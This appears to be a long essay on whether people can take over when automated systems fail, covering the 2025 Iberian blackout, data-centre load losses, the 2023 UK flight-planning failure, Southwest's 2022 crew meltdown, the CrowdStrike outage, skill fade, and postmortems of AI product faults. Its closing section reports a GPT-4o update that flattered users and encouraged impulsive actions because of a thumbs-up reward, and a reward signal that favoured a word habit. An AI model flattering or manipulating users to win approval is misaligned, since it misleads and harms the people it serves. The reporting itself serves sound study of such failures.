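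It took almost 11 months to reach these findings, and they have gaps. According to passages quoted in the website WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026), the panel could not establish why some plants had disconnected because their owners had no fault records. It also could not be sure of the order of many events, because they happened so close together and the equipment's clocks were imperfectly synchronised. The task force on the 2003 blackout had recommended time-synchronised recorders for American grids 21 years before the Iberian one. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain also had too few high-resolution monitors for a full reconstruction of the oscillations.

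The panel could recommend automatic reactors and better relay settings without knowing why every plant disconnected. But an operator who had to understand the event before choosing a remedy would have acted almost a year late.

### Starting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. Normally they take it from the grid. After a total blackout, operators have to perform a black start, which means starting a station without an outside supply. Hydroelectric plants suit this because they need little power to open their gates, and other stations can use diesel generators or batteries.

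Operators then connect the station to a nearby line and a small group of customers. They have to add customers and generation in matching steps, because a small network can absorb only a small imbalance. If they add too many customers at once, the frequency falls and relays shut everything down again. Once this electrical island is stable, its power can start other stations. Finally, the operators bring neighbouring islands to the same frequency and join them.

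On 28 April 2025, Spain began restoring power with help from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, while Portugal started two of its own power stations. The minor trade outlet Power Peak Digest reports that eight electrical islands were operating in Spain by 3:30 p.m. Islands in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other regions collapsed or never started, so operators had to supply those regions from neighbouring areas. Portugal reconnected to Spain at 6:36 p.m. and had its whole transmission grid back at 12:22 a.m. Spain's was restored at about 4 a.m., some 15 and a half hours after a collapse that took 84 seconds.

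Power Magazine lists several reasons for the delay. Some black-start units were hard to start. The national operators' phone lines kept working, but those at local distribution companies and power stations failed, which made it hard for staff to coordinate. As operators re-energised lines, small solar installations that nobody could monitor or control came back by themselves and upset the balance in fragile electrical islands.

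All of these are failures of manual fallback. Black start needs stations, telephones and measuring equipment that work without the grid, and staff who have practised a task they may never have done in a real blackout. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, joint exercises for grid operators and power companies at least as often, and voice links that keep working for 24 hours without the public telephone network. Such equipment sits idle for years, so a company that cuts spending on it will notice no difference until it needs the equipment.

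The relays that cut the lines to France kept the collapse out of the rest of Europe, apart from a brief disturbance near the border. The same connections then supplied some of the first power that Spain used to restart. Deliberately splitting a grid into islands before a cascade can spread also uses disconnection to contain a failure.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

AI already affects grids through demand, because the data centres that train and run AI models use a great deal of electricity. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in Virginia suddenly dropped off the grid. The data centres' own protective equipment had switched them to backup power after a disturbance on the grid, without any utility cutting them off.

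EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains how data centres can destabilise a grid. A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that keeps its computers running when the voltage dips. Its protection settings and backup generators can take a large load off the grid within moments and can also return it quickly. Each owner has good reason to protect its computers from a voltage dip. But if dozens of data centres in one area disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and frequency and voltage rise.

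Virginia's grid lost roughly as much demand as FirstEnergy needed to lose in 2003, and no blackout followed. Losing demand would have relieved Ohio's overloaded lines, but on a balanced grid it creates a surplus of supply that operators must quickly remove. On a grid as short of reactive reserves as Spain's was, a sudden loss of load would raise the voltage when it needed to fall.

The Virginia episode is still an awkward example for an argument about AI, because data centres there also host ordinary websites, business software and storage, and the equipment that disconnected them followed fixed settings. The growth of AI makes such events larger by adding more load with the same sort of protection. AI training adds another problem, because thousands of chips work in step and their power consumption can jump up and down together. NERC has described these swings as a "high impact" risk, according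 to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

NERC published a review of the data-centre losses and issued an industry alert in September 2025. The replies showed that grid companies generally had no adequate procedures for data-centre customers. NERC (2026) admitted that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses. Engineers use those studies to check the N-1 criterion, so a grid could have passed all its tests and still been exposed to a failure that nobody had modelled.

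On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. It was only the third in 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for companies that plan and run the grid. They should

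- collect detailed data on how each data centre behaves during a disturbance, including its battery and relay settings;
- study what would happen if many data centres dropped out together;
- review their studies again when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training;
- test new sites before they enter service, if possible at full load and with the voltage 10 percent too high and too low;
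- work with owners so that data centres stay connected through brief faults;
- install fault recorders;
- set up direct communication with data centres for emergencies.

Most of this work has to happen before a disturbance. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the load reductions and oscillations occur within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". An operator could not telephone a data centre quickly enough to stop it from disconnecting, so the communication links would be most useful in planned operations, or in emergencies that build up slowly, as the one in Ohio did.

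The fault recorders and the review after a change of use address less obvious weaknesses. Without recorders, investigators could be unable to explain why some plants disconnected, as the Iberian panel was. The review matters because a data centre can start to behave quite differently on the grid when its owner changes what its computers do, even if its physical connection stays the same.

The alert's main limitation is that it is advisory. Grid companies had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the actions. NERC also had no direct authority over the data centres, whose batteries and relays cause the problem. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes registering large computing sites and making them subject to reliability standards. The draft criteria cover sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts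 or more and contain over 1 MW of computing equipment. E&E News reported that NERC planned to write the standards by the end of 2026, and that they could take effect in 2027 if federal energy regulators approved them. Until then, much depends on whether data-centre owners will accept slightly more risk to their computers to protect the grid.

### AI in the control room

Machine learning has a more modest role in running the grid itself. Operators use it to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. If tomorrow's forecast is wrong, they usually have hours to notice and can call on reserve generation. The seven actions in NERC's alert concern AI only as a use of electricity, and the Iberian panel's recommendations rely on conventional equipment such as automatic reactors and better monitors.

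Grid operators could give AI more of the work that people failed to do in 2025. A controller that connected reactors within a second or two of a voltage rise might have prevented the Iberian blackout, but a fixed rule that reacts to voltage would be enough for that, and engineers could test it at any voltage they chose to simulate. A learned controller would be more attractive for problems with many interacting causes, where nobody can write a good rule, but operators would also find it hardest to tell within a minute whether the controller was making those problems worse. And since the 2025 blackout was the first of its kind, records of earlier blackouts would have contained no example of it for a learned system to train on.

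AI that only advises operators would carry less of that risk, but the Ohio blackout suggests another. A tool that sorted alarms and showed staff the few that mattered could spare them the kind of flood that overwhelmed the crew at Three Mile Island. But if the tool missed something important, the screen would look normal, and the staff might spend their hour and a half of recovery time unaware of the problem, much as FirstEnergy's operators did. An independent check could regularly send the tool a test alarm, which would be inexpensive and would not require anyone to understand how the tool works.

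## Can people take over when automated transport, logistics and hospital systems stop?

Airlines, airports and hospitals can do part of their work with pen and paper, but nobody can balance a power grid that way. Aircraft can wait on the ground and nurses can write notes by hand, so a failure at an airline, airport or hospital may leave people hours to respond instead of seconds. Three large failures between 2022 and 2024 show how much people managed to do in that time. AI caused none of them, but organisations that hand work to AI would need the same kind of fallback.

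### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over is hard. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest, and lose the easy tasks on which they used to practise.

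Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated process may perform like a beginner. She also warned that people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

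Knowledge of how a process behaves fades too when people don't use it. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that their successors would never learn as much. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do that.

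Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. FirstEnergy's operators were slow to notice this in 2003.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge matched the remedy to the time available. If stopping is simple and cheap, the process should stop automatically. If it can safely run for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. In faster failures, well-practised responses can sometimes give people more time. She argued that nobody should build a process if its failure could cause unacceptable harm within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists.

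### One flight plan

At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace stopped working. NATS (En Route) Plc (NERL) provides air traffic control there. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traced the failure to a single valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

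The software had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, had added waypoints to the route, and the software accepted an exit point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates and then reached DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave the UK before entering it.

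The main processor disconnected itself to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup's separate power supply, data feed and equipment room protected it against a hardware fault, but it ran identical software. Perrow would have called this a common-mode failure.

Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version of the software would have set the plan aside for a person to handle and carried on with the rest. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, substantially rewrote the software in 2021, and the new version lacked this check. NERL had never known the check existed. Staff already corrected a small number of rejected plans by hand, so one more would have added little work.

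### Four hours of data and six hours of repair

Controllers still had their information at first, because the system that supplies their screens holds flight data for the next four hours. The review's timeline shows how long the repair took, which can be compared with this four-hour buffer.

| Time | Since the failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:32 | 0:00 | Both processors stop, and staff begin entering data by hand |
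| 8:59 | 0:27 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 9:06 | 0:34 | A more specialised engineer, on call at home, starts to help remotely |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | The two sides agree that the on-call engineer should come in |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | Limits on the number of flights take effect |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The on-call engineer arrives |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | NERL contacts its own design expert |
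| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored data runs out |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The supplier joins a call |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last limits on flights end |

The repair took almost two hours longer than the stored data lasted. The data was useful for even less time, because it becomes inaccurate as aircraft change speed, height or route. NERL told the panel that after about two hours there are too many changes for people to enter by hand. Storing eight hours of data instead of four would therefore have gained little time.

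Restarting the processors didn't help, because the faulty plan was still at the front of a queue in the system that supplies them with messages. Whenever the two systems reconnected, the queue sent the plan again and the processors stopped again. NERL's engineers knew each system well but not how the two worked together. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that within 30 minutes of hearing from NERL it had found the solution, which was to move the plan to a different queue.

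Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after the supplier joined the call. If NERL had brought the supplier in at 8:59 and the fix had taken as long, processing would have resumed at 10:47, before any limits on flights took effect. This estimate is a little optimistic, because NERL's engineers had already ruled out several causes, which helped the supplier work faster. But it suggests that most of the harm came from the order in which NERL asked for help. Staff followed a procedure of contacting the on-site engineer, then the on-call engineer, then the design expert, and finally the supplier. NERL made decisions jointly, so no single manager was accountable for the whole incident and able to decide to skip a step.

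NERL was also slow to warn others. It told Eurocontrol at 10:43, more than two hours after the failure, that it would need to limit flights, and some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News. Airlines told the panel that they would have preferred an early warning even if the problem then went away. NERL worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Grid operators face a similar dilemma over load shedding.

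### Entering flight plans by hand

In a typical busy hour the software processed about 800 flight plans. Staff entering plans by hand could process about 60. The main control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for entering plans, so each plan took one person about seven minutes. The centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but NERL had trained its staff only to make very small changes. NERL had equipped and staffed manual entry to correct occasional errors, but relied on it when the whole automated system failed.

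Staff used their limited capacity to update data on flights already in the air, which controllers needed first. NERL and Eurocontrol then limited departures to 360 an hour, later to 60, and from 1 p.m. to 30, which kept the work within what people could handle. The panel found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

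NERL estimated that about 200 extra staff, on duty day and night for the busiest seven months of the year, could do 80 percent of the software's work by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year, so seven to nine years of their wages would equal the cost of this one failure. NERL also had a major failure in December 2014, so the cost of the staff is closer to the cost of failures than this one failure suggests. But NERL expected so much manual entry to cause an unacceptable number of errors, and the panel accepted that the expense was not justified. Bainbridge's argument is another reason not to hire them, because staff who waited years for a failure would get little practice at the job.

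When the panel asked about keeping specialised engineers on site at all times, NERL doubted that it could maintain the extra engineers' expertise, because its existing specialists learn by working on projects. The extra engineers would also have cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested covering only the busiest periods.

Some of the knowledge is disappearing anyway. The panel understood that the people who know the old flight data systems will have retired by 2030. NERL now plans to introduce the replacement that year, 15 years later than an earlier target.

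### Southwest loses track of its crews

At NERL, the processors stopped while the stored records were still good. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines' crew-scheduling software kept running, but its records no longer matched where the crews were.

A winter storm forced Southwest to cancel almost all its flights at Denver, its largest station, from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd, and at Chicago Midway for about a day and a half. A quarter of its flight crews start and end work at those two airports. Crews usually fly three-day assignments across the network, so when a crew couldn't leave Denver, its later flights from other cities had no crew either. As the storm moved east, Southwest cancelled more flights at short notice, and each cancellation changed more schedules.

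Southwest's chief operating officer told a US Senate committee that schedulers could not record changes as quickly as they happened (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). Without current schedules, the software could not assign crews to the flights that needed them. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that the program was good at rearranging future flights, but once it fell behind, Southwest had no way to catch up. A learned scheduler would depend on the same records, so however good its decisions, it could not assign a pilot to a flight from Chicago if its data wrongly showed that the pilot was in Denver.

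Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, gave a harsher account at the same hearing. His union negotiates with the airline, so he had an interest in blaming its managers, but many of his details concern things that pilots saw. Schedulers had to match crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. They relied on phone calls to locate crews, but the lines were jammed and crews waited for hours. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers to reach their next assignments, and the airline flew 517 aircraft empty to get them into position. According to Murray, almost all of the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer when they were cancelled.

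If he is right, Southwest had enough pilots and aircraft but couldn't match them. People can match them by hand for a few flights. With thousands, other schedules go out of date during each phone call. A manual process that records changes more slowly than they occur falls further behind the longer it runs.

On 26 December, Southwest decided to cut its schedule by two-thirds for three days, which gave it time to move crews and aircraft back into position. This worked much like load shedding on a power grid. Murray complained that the cuts broke more connections between crews and aircraft, and that managers should first have checked which crews were available. But the airline ran a full schedule from 30 December with few problems, which supports Watterson's view that the reset succeeded. An earlier cut might have stranded fewer people, though managers could not have been sure they needed one.

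Southwest cancelled more than 16,900 flights and stranded over 2 million passengers, according to US Department of Transportation figures reported by Good Morning America. Under the department's *Consent Order* (2025), the airline received a $140 million civil penalty, of which it had to pay $35 million to the Treasury.

Southwest had a warning in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida disrupted its crew network in a similar way. By Murray's figures, the airline cancelled over 2,200 flights and lost $75 million. Murray said that other airlines used the same crew-assignment tool during the 2022 storm without trouble, and he blamed Southwest's outdated procedures and its patchwork of systems. One program rearranged aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews, and another then had to find crews for the new schedule. After the 2022 storm, Southwest began to upgrade the software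 and arranged for extra staff to help schedulers at the first sign of a backlog.

### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on other organisations' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small update meant to collect information about new methods of attack. The update made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then the update had reached 8.5 million computers by Microsoft's estimate, as reported in Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024).

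The rollback protected computers that came online after 05:27, but it could not repair those that had already crashed. A technician had to work on each of those directly. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows computers running the software were back online by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, ten days after the update. The number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the remaining gap means little.

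A central fault can spread to every machine at once, but technicians working by hand have to repair the machines one by one, so recovery time depends on how many technicians there are. Suppose an organisation has 3,000 crashed computers and each takes 15 minutes to fix. That is 750 hours of work, so ten technicians working 12 hours a day would need more than six days, even if they knew the remedy from the start.

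CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, which gave them some protection against faulty updates. It sent smaller updates, like the faulty one, quickly and without this staged release so that the software could respond to new attacks. An automatic checker with a bug of its own approved the faulty file, and staff trusted the checker because earlier updates had worked. CrowdStrike's product also includes machine-learning models, but the company described the update as separate from them. It promised to release such updates gradually in future, starting with a small group of computers.

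Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospitals' internet-facing services and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services directly concerned patients, including access to medical records and scans and the monitoring of unborn babies. About 58 percent of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, and 7.8 percent were out for more than 48 hours.

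Six hours is much shorter than the invented example would suggest, perhaps because staff repaired the most important machines first. Scans from outside can't detect a broken computer on a ward, or whether doctors found another way to see a patient's record. The study therefore shows how widely the update disrupted hospitals but not how much it harmed patients. Tully and colleagues add that working without computers makes medical errors more likely, and that hospitals often prepare poorly for it.

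### Returning to paper

Cyberattacks usually force organisations to work manually for longer, because they cannot trust their computers until they have cleaned or rebuilt them. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (2025), a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, reports that hospitals work under emergency procedures for an average of more than 24 days after a successful attack. Staff can postpone paperwork and routine appointments for a day, but three weeks of delayed work becomes a problem in itself.

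Airports had a shorter disruption in September 2025, when a ransomware attack hit check-in and boarding software that the US company Collins Aerospace supplied to Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other airports. Staff in Brussels checked passengers in by hand but could not handle a normal day's traffic, so the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of the following Monday's departures. Like NERL, it had to reduce flights to the number people could manage. Check-in is simpler than matching crews to aircraft, since one passenger's boarding pass rarely affects another's, so extra staff would have helped more than at Southwest.

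Paper records cannot replace every digital record. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026), a systematic review, describes a cyberattack on the hospital in Dax, France. The hospital tracked the sterilisation of its surgical instruments digitally. When it lost those records, staff could not verify which instruments were safe to use, and the hospital cancelled operations even though it still had surgeons who knew how to operate. The review also includes reports of staff losing track of patients when bed monitoring failed, and of broken paging and door systems that kept staff from giving life-saving care.

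### The scarcest part sets the pace

Manual fallback depends on skill, staff numbers, records and authority. The failures above ran short of different ones.

| Part | What it provides | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | People who can do the task without the system | Prestwick's staff had not learned to enter full flight plans |
| Staff numbers | Enough people and equipment for the volume of work | Swanwick had seven terminals, and technicians had to visit millions of crashed computers |
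| Records | Accurate information on the current state of the work, available without the system | Southwest didn't know where its crews were, and Dax couldn't show which instruments were sterile |
| Authority | Someone who can change to manual work, reduce the service or call for help early | NERL had no single incident manager and called the supplier after four hours |

Having plenty of one part of a fallback doesn't make up for lacking another. More surgeons would not have helped Dax, and more technicians would not have made NERL call its supplier sooner. To improve its fallback, an organisation has to find the part that runs out first.

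Authority is the cheapest to provide. NERL could have named an incident manager and shortened its escalation procedure for much less than the cost of 200 extra staff. Records are also fairly cheap if the organisation prepares them before a failure, for example by regularly printing a list of where every crew or patient is. But the list goes out of date, within hours at an airline, so it helps only if staff can keep updating it.

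Staff are the most expensive part of a manual fallback to keep and the easiest to cut, because an organisation saves money by employing fewer people as soon as the automation works. The invented insulin wholesaler took much longer to restore deliveries once its clerks had left. AI that replaces clerical staff would have the same effect. If the AI also kept the records of the work, a single failure could leave the organisation without the staff or the records it needs to take over.

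### How quickly do people lose a skill?

Skill is harder to assess than the other parts, because people may not notice that their skills have faded until they need them. The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

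Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). At the later rate, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand.

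*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the study's researchers did not assign doctors or patients to groups at random, so differences between the patients, the seasons or other conditions could explain some of the fall. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a plausible fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. An analysis that adjusted for several other factors still found a lower detection rate after the doctors' exposure to AI.

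Detection rates fell even though the doctors were experienced. The research team told The Hospitalist that every participant had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The team also said the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, but that difference may be partly due to chance. A centre whose rate was unusually high in one three-month period would probably have a lower one in the next, whether or not it introduced AI.

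Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, or grown used to waiting for the tool to mark suspicious areas. If so, they might recover quickly with practice, but they would still be at their worst on the first day of an outage. The outage would do more harm than the loss of the tool's help alone, because for a while the doctors would perform worse than they did before they had it.

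The same review's search found no other direct evidence on whether doctors' unassisted performance falls after they use AI. A prospective trial, in which researchers decide what to measure before it begins, can rule out some of the other explanations for such a fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used this design in Norway for *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They included doctors with different levels of experience, who might learn from the tool as well as come to depend on it.

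Research on pilots suggests that manual skills last better than mental ones. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge was right to worry about knowledge of the current situation, though she may have worried too much about hand control, at least for pilots. Organisations that use AI for planning and diagnosis are handing over the kind of work that gave these pilots more trouble.

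### Does practice preserve skill?

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In studies she cited, simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some faults. But learning to recognise familiar faults did not prepare people for unknown ones or teach them which remedy to choose. Because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, she thought training should concentrate on general problem-solving strategies.

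Practising manual fallback partly avoids this difficulty, because staff who rehearse a day without the scheduling software don't need to know why it failed. The same rehearsal prepares them for a bug, a cyberattack or a faulty AI model, as long as the exercise also removes the records and communications they would lose in a real failure.

Occasional practice may not be enough, however. After their centres introduced AI, the Polish doctors still did an average of about 34 colonoscopies each without it in three months, yet their detection rate fell. An airline or hospital that switched off its AI for one afternoon a year would give its staff far less practice than that. It might still learn a good deal about its records, its staffing and who is in charge, and that knowledge doesn't fade the way skills do.

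During NERL's failure, airlines and airports joined telephone conferences for updates, but the conference system could not handle everyone who needed it. The panel thought a realistic test would have exposed this beforehand. A report on NERL's 2014 failure had already criticised the lack of joint planning for major incidents, and almost nine years later the panel again had to recommend regular rehearsals for the whole industry. It noted that such rehearsals are common in other industries.

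In January 2023, weeks after Southwest's own failure, a federal system that sends safety notices to pilots broke down, and Watterson told the Senate that the airline had used the occasion to try some of its new measures. That was useful practice, but it came while everyone at the airline still remembered the failure. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. An organisation whose AI has worked well for ten years will have many staff who have never done the job without it, and managers who have never seen a reason to pay for the practice.

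## How long does it take to find out why a learned component failed?

A hospital can return to paper without knowing why its computers failed, but its engineers usually need to know why before they can trust the computers again. When the UK's flight-planning software failed in 2023, the supplier could search written instructions for the fault, and it found a remedy within about half an hour of joining in. A trained model has no such instructions to read. AI developers and one internet company that relies on machine learning have reported taking from about two hours to about four months to explain their own failures. In most cases, the fault was in the ordinary software around the model.

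### Faults in code and faults in training

Once engineers find the faulty line in written code, they can usually see why it produced the wrong result, and they can often change it without touching the rest of the program.

The neural networks behind today's AI models combine their input with millions or billions of numbers called weights. During training, software sets these weights by comparing the model's answers with examples or scoring them, then adjusting the weights slightly so that later answers score better. Each behaviour depends on many weights and each weight affects many behaviours, so an engineer who sees a bad answer can't trace it to a single weight. The cause is usually in the training data or in how the training software scored answers. Repairing the model may require more training, which can change behaviour that was fine before.

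An AI product contains ordinary code as well as a model. The code sends each request to a server, picks words using the probabilities that the model calculates, and keeps the history of the conversation. A fault in any of these places may simply look like a worse answer to a user.

After a learned component fails, someone has to notice the bad output, reproduce it, locate the cause, and confirm that the fix works. A learned component can make each of these tasks harder. Its wrong answers often look plausible, so they are easy to miss. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the same request may fail once and succeed the next time. Engineers can't read the cause from the weights. Because answers vary even when nothing has been changed, engineers may need a great many of them to tell whether a fix has worked.

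### An update that flattered users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company completed the release on Friday and watched the reactions for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

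This fault was in the model itself. OpenAI had combined several changes, one of which rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. On 2 May, eight days after the release began, the company still called this explanation an "early assessment".

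OpenAI could have noticed the problem sooner, because some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, no test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. If its explanation is right, engineers had to find a bad combination of changes rather than a single bad change. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues more generally that accidents can happen when no component has failed individually, and that some have no single root cause.

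### Three overlapping faults

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three faults in the software that runs the model.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | 4 September | 30 |
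| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 |

The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a change to how servers shared work greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them to such a routine change.

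Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August because the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also had trouble reproducing the faults, because privacy rules limited which conversations they could read, and the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running.

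The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, had contained its bug for some time. A workaround that engineers added for a different problem in December 2024 happened to hide the bug. They removed the workaround the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause of that other problem. Knight Capital's old trading function was similarly harmless for years, until a change elsewhere activated it.

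On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that staff had identified the causes. They had still been unable to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there anyway.

### An outage that looked like an attack

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites and protects them from attack. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make the estimate. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes and sends it across its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

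Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of its 18 November failure. At 11:05 UTC staff changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the feature file began to return duplicate entries. These pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features past the software's limit of 200, and the programs that carried customers' traffic crashed. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, although the account's opening paragraph puts the start at 11:20.

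An automated test detected the trouble at 11:31, but finding the cause took much longer. The database was partway through an update, so every five minutes it could produce either a good or a bad file, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected a large attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page also went down. Another company's systems hosted that page, and the timing was a coincidence. By 13:37, a little over two hours after the first errors, staff were confident that the feature file was responsible. They sent out an earlier version at 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06.

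The model had not malfunctioned. The failure was different for customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software. Their sites stayed up, but every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. If this had happened alone, it might have taken longer to notice than a crash, because a wrong score looks like the model's normal output.

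### Cases from 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the model's default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on 7 April. A change on 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later step, which made Claude seem forgetful. Human and automated reviews missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments masked it when staff tried to reproduce it. Staff took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

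On 16 April, after weeks of testing had shown no problem, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep answers short. The company then removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and measured the results on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The fault was in a line of plain English, but engineers could not have learned its effect on code by reading the line. They had to measure the effect because it depended on the learned weights.

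OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found the cause of a fault in a trained model. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often than before. At first the habit didn't seem alarming. It grew with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of "goblin". They then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher.

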